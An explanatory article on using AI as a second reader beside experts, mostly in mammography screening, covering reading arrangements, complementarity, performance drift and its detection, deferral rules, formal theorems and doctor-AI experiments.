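# AI as a Second Reviewer of Expert Decisions, and How to Detect When Its Performance Declines

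## The roles an AI can take beside an expert, and what drift means

A second reviewer is a person or AI system that judges the same case as an expert. People have long served as second reviewers in work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as when a second pathologist examines a slide or a second engineer checks a calculation. As machine-learning systems came to match specialists on some narrow tasks, hospitals, courts and public agencies began to use them alongside experts. Some of these systems check a judgement, others sort cases by risk, and a few decide cases outright. There has been much more research on whether experts decide better with these systems than on whether anyone would notice if the arrangement got worse after two years of use.

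Most of the strong evidence comes from medicine, and much of it from breast cancer screening. Screening suits this research because services read many similar images and record each reader's decision, and later diagnoses show who was right. Some services also use AI readers already. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) mentions clinics in the United States and Hungary and the screening programme of the Danish capital region. Evidence from law and other fields is thinner.

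### One mammogram, five arrangements

Take a woman of 58 whose mammogram (a set of four X-ray images) contains a small, faint tumour.

In the British screening programme, two people, called the first and second readers, examine each woman's images. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* that the second reader knows the first reader's verdict at some services but not at others. If the two disagree, a panel arbitrates, and some services send the panel every case that either reader flagged. Either reader can therefore catch a tumour that the other missed, and the panel can overrule a false alarm, but a tumour that both readers miss goes undetected. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers 257,671 Danish mammograms, the first reader alone caught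 63.7% of cancers, while two readers with arbitration caught 73.9% and correctly cleared practically the same share of healthy women.

When AI advises a reader, it marks suspicious areas on the scan and may add a score. The reader sees both while reading, and the AI has no vote. A mark can draw her attention to a tumour she had passed over, and she can dismiss a mark on a harmless calcified blood vessel. But she can only catch the AI's mistakes if she has formed her own view. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, weakens this protection, and a scan without marks can look safer than it is. Where two readers see the same marks, one bad mark can mislead both. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* and found only two that tested this arrangement. The pooled estimate from those two was 31%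 more cancers found, but the confidence interval, from 10% fewer to 91% more, is too wide to show whether the advice increases detection.

The AI can also replace the second reader. The human and the AI judge the scan separately, and human arbiters settle any disagreements. Each can catch what the other misses, if the arbiters side with whichever was right.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had 22 readers arbitrate real cases drawn from 50,000 women at two London centres. They looked in particular at interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screening visits, after readers have cleared the earlier scan. The first reader and the AI had together flagged 32.4% of these cancers, but after arbitration only 8.8% were still flagged. Arbiters overruled the AI in 93 women who had cancer or developed it before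 or at the next screen. They had some reason to doubt the AI, which had failed to locate the tumour correctly in 36 of the 84 such cases where experts had recorded its position. Arbitration also served its main purpose, raising the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%.

Kelly and colleagues had earlier simulated the same swap with the same AI and estimated that it would increase the number of cancers detected by about 18 to 20%. Using live arbiters, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the swap and 7.6 with two human readers, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gap between the simulated and live results is probably due to cases the arbiters dismissed.

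De Vries, Lip and colleagues tried a more cautious variant in Scotland, using the AI only after two human readers had finished. Of 10,889 scans, it flagged 1,345 that had not led to a recall after routine reading. Human reviewers looked at these again, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. Used this way, the AI can catch cancers that both readers missed without replacing either reader, but people must also review the 1,290 flagged scans that do not lead to a recall.

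Triage means using an AI score to decide how much human review a case gets. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sossavi and colleagues describe, scans scoring 1 to 7 went to one reader without AI marks, scans scoring 8 or 9 to one reader with marks, and scans scoring 10 to two readers with marks. A scan showing a faint tumour would therefore get two readers if it scored 10 but only one if it scored 6. That one reader can still catch the AI's mistake, but if they miss the tumour too, no second reader will check the scan. Faint tumours are the kind of case that both the AI and the reader might miss. The value of a second reviewer depends largely on error correlation, the degree to which two judges fail on the same cases.

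Finally, the AI can clear the scan alone. In this role, called delegation, its decision takes effect without an expert reviewing the case. Services would normally combine delegation with deferral, a rule by which the AI decides some cases and passes the others to a human. In the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the AI cleared between 20% and 70% of scans this way. If the woman's scan is among them, no reader can catch the error, and the next chance to catch it comes when she feels a lump or attends her next screen. Some designs also let the AI recall women without a human reading. A mistaken recall is easier to catch, because the follow-up clinic examines every woman the AI recalls. The Norwegian study *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* treats replacing one of two readers as the furthest that services can currently go. It bases this limit on European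 guidelines on double reading and its authors' understanding of the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires.

The choice among these arrangements changes the results even when the AI stays the same. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* tested one commercial system on 249,402 Danish mammograms in three simulated roles, each of which saved about half the human reading. As first reader, the AI barely changed detection. As second reader, it lowered the share of cancers caught by 1.58%. When it replaced both readers for the mammograms with the lowest and highest scores, it raised that share by 1.33%. The AI's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to the results a hospital will get.

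### Complementarity and augmentation

"Better with AI" can mean two things. Suppose that out of 100 cases, an expert working alone decides 80 correctly, an AI alone 90, and the expert using the AI 86.

The expert has gained six cases. That is augmentation: a human with AI performs better than the human alone. But the pair has not achieved complementarity, which requires a human and an AI together to perform better than the better of the two alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the condition in terms of errors: the pair's loss must be smaller than the minimum of the human's loss and the AI's loss. The pair makes 14 errors, the human 20 and the AI 10. Fourteen beats twenty and loses to ten. (Some researchers call complementarity "human-AI synergy"; it is the same test.)

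A hospital that only compared its doctors with and without the AI would report a success here and never learn that the AI alone made fewer mistakes. That alone doesn't mean the hospital should replace its doctors. Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity concerns only relative accuracy. Two poor judges can pass the test by being slightly more accurate together than either is alone, and a pair can pass it overall while doing worse for some group of patients. Complementarity can also be computed only for past cases whose right answers are known, so it doesn't show whether a doctor should follow the AI on her current patient.

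### Sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard

Counting correct decisions works badly when the thing to be found is rare. Imagine 1,000 women at screening, 8 of whom have cancer, and a reader who produces these results:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Cleared | 2 | 968 | 970 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

The reader is right 974 times, an accuracy of 97.4%. A rule that clears every woman without looking is right 992 times.

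Researchers therefore use two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a reader catches, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the reader correctly clears, here 968 of 992, or 97.6%. The useless rule has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

For an AI, both numbers depend on the operating point, the score threshold above which it flags a case. With a lower threshold, the AI might catch 7 of the 8 cancers but flag 60 healthy women instead of 24. Its ability to tell cancers from healthy cases would be the same, but someone would have decided that finding one more cancer is worth 36 more false alarms. The vendor of the AI in the Scottish study had set four operating points in advance.

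Both numbers also depend on the reference standard, the best available account of the right answer. The Danish study of 257,671 mammograms counted a woman as having cancer if tissue analysis confirmed it, and as healthy if she stayed free of cancer for 24 months. Kelly and colleagues followed women for up to 39 months. The choice of standard can change the result greatly. For the same readers, AI and images, Warren and colleagues report that the human-AI pair had a sensitivity of 49.2% when they count every cancer that appeared within 39 months, and 92.3% when they count only the cancers that screening had found at the time. The second count also makes the original human readers look better, because it includes only cancers they found. If the two missed cancers in the table above were discovered a year later, a service that had stopped counting on screening day would have recorded six out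 of six.

### What changes when performance drifts

Performance drift is a change over time in how often a deployed system, or the people who use it, are right. A model that has not changed since it was purchased can still drift because the conditions around it change.

One cause is input shift, a change in the cases a system receives, which a new scanner alone can produce. Kelly and colleagues found that their AI flagged 6.3% of women whose images came from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those from a newer model by the same manufacturer. They then ran the AI silently at two London services in the winter of 2023–24, using thresholds they had set on images from around 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked cases as well as before, with a 0.98 probability in both periods of scoring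 a cancerous breast higher than a healthy one. Most of the problem was the threshold, and raising it lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that an AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. For the later Scottish study, the researchers paused all changes to the scanners.

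Inputs can drift in systems that work from patient records as well as in those that work from images. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists changes in coding conventions and documentation habits among the causes.

Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input. Suppose a medical body redraws the line between growths that need treatment and growths that doctors should leave alone. The same image might then justify recalling a patient in December but not in January, and a model trained on the old rule will keep applying it. According to *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, models that forecast hospital occupancy went wrong when COVID-19 brought in much sicker patients and people with milder illness used hospitals less, because the old relation between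 the data and the outcome no longer held.

Sometimes the vendor changes the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one product on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer version to 93.5%. The newer version did no better on interval cancers, the ones that human readers had missed (45.0% for the older version and 44.5% for the newer). It also gave a lower score to eleven screen-detected cancers that had received the top score from the older version. Under a triage rule like MASAI's, one reader instead of two would have examined the mammograms of each of those eleven women.

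Users change too. Kelly and colleagues noticed that human readers had become more specific between the older images and the trial, so the standard for judging the AI had changed along with the AI's performance. The readers in that trial never saw the AI's output. Readers who do see it may adapt their habits to it. A radiologist who has dismissed two hundred bad marks may dismiss the next good one, and another may stop searching scans that have no marks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, records a workshop participant's term for such changes, "interpretive drift", and lists user behaviour among the things that monitoring still captures poorly.

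In practice, the causes of drift occur together. Kelly and colleagues tuned and tested on data collected eight years apart, and they attribute what they saw to new machines, changed readers and a different mix of patients. Separating the causes takes deliberate work. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a model that the US veterans' health service uses, researchers measured changes in inputs and outcomes separately, then retrained the model without the suspect inputs.

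### Why a decline can go unseen

A false alarm is discovered quickly, because the clinic examines the woman and finds nothing, but a missed cancer can go unrecorded for years. British women attend screening every three years, so with a 39-month follow-up, a cancer that a reader misses in October 2026 may not count as a miss until January 2030. By then the hospital may well have a new scanner and a new version of the AI, so the finding would describe a system that no longer exists. The Scottish study screened women in 2023 and was published in March 2026, but it still could not report the true sensitivity of either the readers or the AI.

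Some outcomes are never known, because women move away or stop attending screening. Kelly and colleagues excluded women without a later negative screen, and acknowledge that they may have lost underserved patients as a result. Outside medicine, the decision itself can prevent anyone from learning the outcome. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail, for example, does not find out whether he would have returned for trial.

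Services can have experts check an audit sample, a set of cases drawn from the system's outputs. They can also use label-free monitoring, which means looking for decline without knowing the right answers. Kelly and colleagues did this by tracking how many women the AI flagged, since outcomes were not yet available, and caught their badly placed threshold within about two weeks. But the recall rate, the share of women flagged, mostly reflects false alarms, so a drop in sensitivity may barely change it. If the reader in the table above misses one more cancer in every 1,000 women, sensitivity falls from 75% to 62.5%, a serious failure for a screening programme, while the number of women flagged falls only from 30 to 29.

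## When two fallible judges do better than one: the formal conditions

Simple arithmetic shows how much error correlation takes away from the value of a second reader.

### Error correlation

Suppose two readers each catch 75% of cancers, and the service recalls a woman if either reader flags her scan. The service then misses a cancer only when both readers miss it. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more or less likely, both readers miss 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of cancers, and the pair catches the other 93.75%.

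Now let the errors be correlated. Write e₁ and e₂ for the two miss rates and ρ for the correlation between the misses, which is 0 for independent readers and 1 for readers who miss exactly the same cancers. The definition of correlation gives

share that both miss = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

With both miss rates at 0.25, the square root is 0.1875. A correlation of 0.5 adds about 0.094 to the 0.0625 expected if misses were independent, so both readers miss 15.6% of cancers and the pair catches 84.4%. The second reader adds half as many detections as it would if misses were independent.

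Two readers who don't see each other's decisions can still make correlated errors, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all cancers are so plain that every reader catches them, and each reader independently has a 50% chance of catching each of the faint ones. Each reader then catches 75% of all cancers, but both miss 12.5%, twice the 6.25% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is one third, due entirely to the difference in difficulty between plain and faint cancers.

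Recalling every woman whom either reader flags also lowers specificity. If each reader correctly clears 97% of healthy women and their false alarms are independent, both clear only 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.1%. Among 1,000 women of whom 8 have cancer, adding the second reader raises false alarms from about 30 to about 59 and finds at most one or two more cancers. Correlated false alarms reduce this harm, because when both readers flag the same healthy women, fewer are recalled in total.

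Arbitration recovers much of the loss. With independent errors, exactly one reader flags 37.5% of the cancers and 5.8% of the healthy scans. Suppose the arbiter upholds 80% of the correct lone flags and dismisses 80% of the mistaken ones. The pair then does better than a single reader on both measures:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 75% | 97% |
| Either flags, independent errors | 93.75% | 94.1% |
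| Either flags, correlation 0.5 | 84.4% | 95.5% |
| Arbitration, independent errors | 86.3% | 98.7% |
| Arbitration, correlation 0.5 | 80.6% | 97.9% |

An arbiter who tossed a coin would bring both figures back to those of one reader. At any correlation below 1, arbitration between two equally good readers finds more cancers than one reader only if the arbiter upholds more than half of the correct flags raised by only one of them. The London arbiters whom Warren and colleagues studied upheld only about a quarter of the flags on interval cancers.

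### Taking advice

An expert who receives advice from an AI is a reader and an arbiter at once. Suppose she decides 100 cases alone, then sees the AI's answer to each and decides again. The first answers compare like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 78 | 7 |
| Expert wrong | 12 | 3 |

Alone, the expert scores 85 and the AI 90. Let *a* be the share of correct advice she accepts in the 12 cases where she was wrong, and *b* the share of wrong advice she resists in the 7 cases where she was right. If she keeps every answer that the AI shares, her final score is

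78 + 12a + 7b.

To beat the AI's 90, she needs 7b > 12(1 − a), which means she must keep more right answers of her own than she rejects from the AI. If she accepts 90% of the correct advice, she must resist more than about 17% of the wrong advice. That threshold rises to about 34% if she accepts 80% of the correct advice, and to about 69% if she accepts 60%. If she accepts less than about 42%, she cannot beat the AI even if she resists all the wrong advice. An expert who accepts half the correct advice and resists half the wrong advice scores 87.5, which is augmentation without complementarity.

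The expert cannot outscore the AI by accepting its answers at a fixed rate. If she accepts the AI's answer in the same share *p* of disagreements whether it is right or wrong, her score is 85 + 5*p*, which reaches 90, the AI's own score, only when she always accepts. To score above 90, she has to accept the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers can measure how well experts do this by having them answer before and after they see the advice.

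A perfect selector, who always sided with whichever judge was right, would score 97. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the 7 cases that only the human gets right the "opportunity" in passing cases from the AI to the human, and the 12 that only the AI gets right the "risk". Error correlation shrinks the opportunity even when neither judge's accuracy changes. If the scores were still 85 and 90 but the errors were independent, both judges would be wrong in 1.5 cases instead of 3, the opportunity would be 8.5, and a perfect selector would score 98.5. If the human also failed on all 10 of the AI's mistakes, the opportunity would be zero and a perfect selector would only match the AI's score of 90.

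The formula applies only to what Ferrario and colleagues call reliance, in which the final answer is always the human's or the AI's. When there are more than two possible answers, an exchange between the human and the AI can also produce one that neither proposed. An expert who sees the AI's advice before looking at the case has no independent first answer, so the four counts change. For this reason, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tracks human accuracy separately on the cases the AI got right (here 78 of 90) and the cases it got wrong (7 of 10), and holds the AI fixed when comparing forms of assistance.

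### Deferral

A perfect selector would have to know who is right. Deferral is a practical approximation, in which a rule estimates beforehand who is more likely to be right and sends the case there. The AI should pass a case to the expert when

expert's expected loss + cost of review < AI's expected loss.

Suppose a wrong decision is a loss of 100 units and an expert review is a loss of 5. On a blurred scan, the AI has a 30% chance of error and the expert has a 10% chance. The expected loss is 10 + 5 = 15 units if the expert decides and 30 if the AI does, so the AI should pass the scan to the expert. On a clear scan, the AI's chance of error is 4% and the expert's is 2%. The expected loss is then 2 + 5 = 7 units if the expert decides and 4 if the AI does, so the AI should keep the case even though the expert is more accurate.

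Developers train such a rule on past cases for which they have both the right answer and the expert's decision. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) treats passing the case on as one more possible answer. A model that chooses among five diagnoses computes six scores, and the expert gets the case when the sixth score is the highest. Developers want to minimise the loss of the whole system, which counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. This count is hard to minimise directly because it stays flat under small changes to the model and then jumps. Developers therefore minimise a smooth stand-in called a surrogate loss, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, given enough data, also minimises the real loss.

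Some methods, such as the one in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022), train the diagnostic model and the deferral rule together so that the model can concentrate on cases that experts get wrong. Others take a finished model and learn only when to defer, which is the realistic option for a hospital that has bought a product. When there are several experts to choose from, the method gives each one a score, as in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023). The training data then become expensive because collecting them means paying all of those experts to judge the training cases. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to reduce that cost.

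The rule's weak point is its estimate of the expert's accuracy. Suppose the 10% error rate came from an ordinary mix of scans, but the expert is wrong on 35% of blurred scans. The expected loss from passing on a blurred scan is then 35 + 5 = 40 units, compared with 30 if the AI decides. The rule increases losses on the cases it was meant to improve, while appearing to work as designed. If the estimate is too pessimistic, the AI keeps cases that the expert would have got right.

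Even a good estimate can become outdated, because the expert who supplied the training decisions may leave, or may read scans differently once the AI sends her only difficult ones. The same comparison of losses also supports delegating the remaining cases to the AI, so an error in it can affect cases that no human sees.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Learning a deferral rule requires records of how the expert and the AI did on the same cases. Without such records, the expert may see the AI's probability next to her own and have to combine the two somehow. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that almost no fixed way of combining them is safe.

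Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, scored by the share of right answers. Each judge gives a probability and is calibrated, which means that of the cases to which a judge gives 30%, exactly 30% turn out positive. The combining rule uses only the probabilities, and always turns the same pair of probabilities into the same answer. A rule is "reliable" if it never does worse than the *less* accurate judge, whatever the cases are like. That is a low bar. Yet every reliable rule has to follow the same judge on every case, except where another judge is certain and gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (Where the favoured judge gives exactly 50%, the rule must always break the tie the same way.)

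The construction in the proof yields a small example, in which two judges look at 24 scans:

| Scans | Truth | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cancer | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | Cancer | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | Healthy | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | Healthy | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 7 | Healthy | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| 7 | Healthy | 30% | 0% | 15% |

Both judges are calibrated. Judge 1 gives a 60% probability of cancer to five scans, three of which show cancer, and 30% to ten scans, three of which show cancer. If each judge works alone and flags every scan above 50%, each gets 19 of the 24 scans right and finds three of the six cancers. Averaging their probabilities puts all six cancers at 45%, so the pair misses all six and gets 18 scans right. Siding with the more confident judge also misses all six, because 30% is further from 50% than 60% is.

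The two probabilities together are enough for a perfect score. Whenever one judge gives 60% and the other 30%, the scan shows cancer. But you can't learn this from either judge's calibration. You need a record of both judges' probabilities on the same scans, along with the right answers.

Peng and colleagues prove the general result by constructing a counterexample of this kind for any rule. If the rule sometimes disagrees with Judge 1, it does so at some pair of probabilities. They create cases with that pair that the rule gets wrong, then add others to keep both judges calibrated. They do the same for Judge 2 and combine the two sets of cases.

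The exception for certainty allows one form of collaboration, in which one judge decides every case and the other may overrule only when certain. If Judge 1 decides the 24 scans and Judge 2 can overrule with a 0%, the pair gets 21 right, two more than either judge alone. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a judge who says 95% is right in 95% of all such cases but may be wrong in most of those where the other judge disagrees. The arrangement would suit an AI whose only job is to catch obvious mistakes, such as a report that describes the wrong breast.

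The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee, so a rule that fails on a contrived set of scans may still do well in a real clinic, and averaging often does. The result also depends on measuring performance by the number of right answers. Under squared error, as Peng and colleagues point out, averaging is never worse than the worse judge. They leave open the case of questions with more than two possible answers. The theorem also does not apply to rules that developers fit to joint records of both judges, such as learned deferral.

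### The formal results of 2026

Several papers from 2026 try to state exactly when a human and an AI gain from each other. They do not all define gain the same way, and some of their theorems fail when checked.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give two conditions. Human Correction holds if, when the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the human is right more often than not. Algorithmic Correction is the same condition with the roles reversed. As long as nobody overturns an answer on which both agree, the two together are equivalent to complementarity, meaning that the team outscores each judge alone. In the example of 100 cases they become 7b > 12(1 − a) and 12a > 7(1 − b). The proof is sound, since it amounts to subtracting each judge's score from the team's. But the result adds little, because checking the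 conditions requires knowing who was right in each disagreement, and anyone who knows that can compare the scores directly.

Another theorem in the paper, on "appropriate reliance", is partly wrong. Appropriate reliance means that the expert accepts correct advice more often than she refuses it, and resists wrong advice more often than she gives in to it. Campagner and colleagues list eight circumstances in which this is supposed to guarantee complementarity, but in two of them it does not. Suppose that both judges are initially right in 50 of 100 cases. In another 35 only the expert is right, and she keeps 20 of those answers and gives up 15. In the remaining 15 only the AI is right, and she accepts 10 of its answers and refuses 5. These numbers satisfy every premise of one of the two circumstances, yet the expert gets 85 cases right alone and 80 with advice, because she gives up 15 correct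 answers and gains only 10. Swapping the roles of the expert and the AI gives a counterexample for the other circumstance.

The same paper applies its conditions to seven clinical datasets and finds complementarity in three. In the other four, Human Correction failed and the AI alone beat the doctors who used it. The paper's counts suggest this was mostly because the doctors ignored the AI when it was right. In the knee MRI study, radiologists kept a wrong answer against correct advice 238 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 21 times. The imbalance ran in the same direction in the other three studies. Campagner and colleagues instead explain the result as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

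Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that above a precise level of error correlation, no way of combining two judges' answers and confidence can outperform the better judge alone. For equally accurate judges, this threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy. By that estimate, if two radiologists are each right 75% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.80, combining their judgments could not make them more accurate than either alone.

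The paper's general formula for the correlation threshold is unreliable. For two judges who are each 80% accurate, it gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. A footnote restricts the formula to judges who are barely better than guessing, yet the paper's own examples use good judges. Another theorem gives bounds on the achievable gain, but the lower bound can exceed the upper one. If the better judge errs in 1% of cases and the judges differ by one unit in how well their confidence tracks the truth, the lower bound is 20 percentage points and the upper bound is 8. The paper only sketches its proofs and leaves the details to an extended version.

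The impossibility claim also conflicts with the standard model the paper builds on, in which each judge perceives a signal blurred by normally distributed noise. When two equally good judges pool what they perceive, their ability to tell yes from no grows by a factor of √(2/(1 + r)), where r is the correlation of their noise. That factor is above 1 whenever r is below 1, so pooling still helps slightly when the noise is highly correlated. At r = 0.95, two judges who are each right on 75% of questions split evenly between yes and no reach about 75.3% together. The paper's data are more believable than its theorem. Across 4,000 human-AI pairs labelling images, pairs below the supposed threshold gained 4.2% on average and pairs above it gained 0.3%, as one would expect from the simple arithmetic of correlated errors.

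A more careful result concerns people who don't know how good their AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can be sure of gaining from its advice. Despite the title, the gain they study is augmentation. Both judges estimate a number, with normally distributed errors, and the score is squared error. If the person knows exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth, any new information in them helps. If she knows only that their covariance with the truth is at least δ, a guaranteed gain requires

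γ < δ × (share of the variance in her own estimates that is noise),

where γ is the largest covariance between her errors and the AI's that she cannot rule out.

When δ is 0.4, γ must stay below 0.2 if half the variance in the expert's estimates is noise, and below 0.04 if only a tenth is. The better the expert, the less error the two judges can share before the condition fails. The condition always holds if their errors are independent or negatively correlated.

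The derivation is correct, but it requires her to know her own accuracy and how closely the AI's estimates follow hers. Byun and Wilder then compared people with large language models on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found that their errors were positively correlated, which is the difficult case. Prompting the models to look for what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. The result also matters for drift, because when a vendor replaces the model, even an experienced user no longer knows δ.

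Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, sets a higher standard by comparing the team with the perfect selector, which scores 97 in the example, instead of with the better judge, which scores 90. No rule can beat the perfect selector by picking one of the two answers or by settling on a probability between the two judges' probabilities, because one of the judges is always at least as close to the truth. A rule can beat it on numerical estimates. If one judge estimates 10, the other estimates 14, and the truth is 12, the average is closer than either. The proofs of these claims are simple and correct. For yes-or-no decisions, though, it makes more sense to treat 97 as the upper limit than as the passing score. A team that scored 93 would fail Ferrario's test, but a hospital should still want it because it would outperform the better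 judge.

### What the expert sees and the AI does not

All of these conditions depend on the two judges failing on different cases, which may happen because each knows something the other does not. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) express the gain from advice as the value of the new information the AI brings minus the harm from misusing it. This formula is exact for squared error and for logarithmic loss, a standard way to score predicted probabilities, but not for a count of correct decisions.

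The more the AI's evidence overlaps with the expert's, the less new information it adds. Suppose an expert estimates a quantity by averaging four equally reliable findings, each with an error variance of 1. Her expected squared error is 0.25. An AI that works from two more such findings could reduce this to 0.167. If the AI instead works from two of the same four, it adds nothing, and an expert who treats its estimate as separate evidence counts those two findings twice, which raises her expected squared error to 0.278. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They conclude that if people keep making it while the AI keeps improving, the AI alone eventually does best. This conclusion does not apply to an expert who learns to allow for the overlap.

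Wrongly assuming that two judges' errors are independent does the most harm when the judges agree. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and two judges who each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one judge means a 6.5% chance of disease. Flags from both mean an 83.1% chance if their errors are independent. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 among both the sick and the healthy, the formula at the start of this section gives a chance of only 10.5%, so a doctor who treated every patient with two flags would be treating healthy people about nine times out of ten.

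*COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an expert's private information as the best result anyone could achieve with that information and the AI's recommendation together, minus the best result from the recommendation alone. In the paper's radiology example, the AI has only the chest X-ray, while the clinician also has the radiology report and the patient's history.

Suppose the AI gives 100 patients the same 30% risk of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. A doctor with no other information treats none of them and is wrong about 30. If the patients' histories show that 20 had earlier heart trouble, and 16 of those 20 have heart disease against 14 of the other 80, she can treat those 20 and be wrong about only 18 of the 100, which is 12 fewer errors. If the histories had only separated patients with a 45% risk from patients with a 26% risk, they would not have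 reduced her errors, because every patient's risk would still be below 50% and she would still treat no one.

An AI can have private information even when it works from the same source as the expert. In the Scottish screening study, the AI read the same mammograms as the two human readers and still flagged cancers that both had missed. Amin and colleagues use an AI that reads the same X-ray as the expert as an example of advice that adds almost nothing, but that holds only if the expert has already extracted everything useful from the image.

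The advantage can also shrink. Amin and colleagues expect overlap to stay roughly constant as models improve on the same kind of data, but to change when an AI gains access to new data or experts change what they look at. If a hospital connects its AI to patient histories, the AI may improve while its doctors have less to add.

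## Controlled experiments with experts and AI advice

Experiments can measure how often experts accept an AI's advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong, because researchers know the right answers and can control the advice.

### The record up to mid-2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put the results on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

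On average across the experiments, people with an AI did better than people without one, by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

The average hides a sharp split. Where the human alone was better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. They point to two tasks from one study, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

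| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

These scores fit their explanation. If human and AI errors were independent, and people kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with it, the scores imply that when only one of the two was right, people sided with the right answer about 60% of the time for hotel reviews and about 86% for birds. On the hotel reviews, they would have done better by always following the AI, which would have been right in 69% of those cases.

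The results vary widely, and nearly all of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. For example, some participants were doctors, while others were students or people doing small online jobs. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly harsh, because when two noisy scores are close, the higher one is probably partly due to luck. Margondai, Rader and colleagues caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that most of these experiments used simple classifiers and predate today's language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

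The split still implies that complementarity should become rarer as AI improves, even while AI continues to help experts perform better. When AI overtakes people on a task, that task moves from the group where combining the two helped to the group where it hurt.

### Doctors with newer models

Experiments since 2023 mostly support this. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors up to six vignettes (short written case histories). Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

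*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger model on more realistic cases, using questions that doctors had actually sent to specialists, with the gaps and irrelevant details left in. In the randomised part of the study, 101 generalist doctors each wrote management plans for six cases, two with ordinary references, two with a GPT-5.4 chat, and two with any tool they liked. The AI raised their scores, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. When they used the AI, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average.

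Many of the doctors had left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Wu and colleagues calculate that plans including those recommendations would have outperformed both the doctor and the AI. The calculation uses specialists' ratings to identify the valuable recommendations. A doctor writing a plan doesn't have those ratings, so the result is closer to what a perfect selector would achieve than to what a clinic could expect. Still, the doctors and the AI had thought of different things, so combining their ideas could improve the plans. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in the AI systems' own advice were omissions, which a second list of suggestions can repair.

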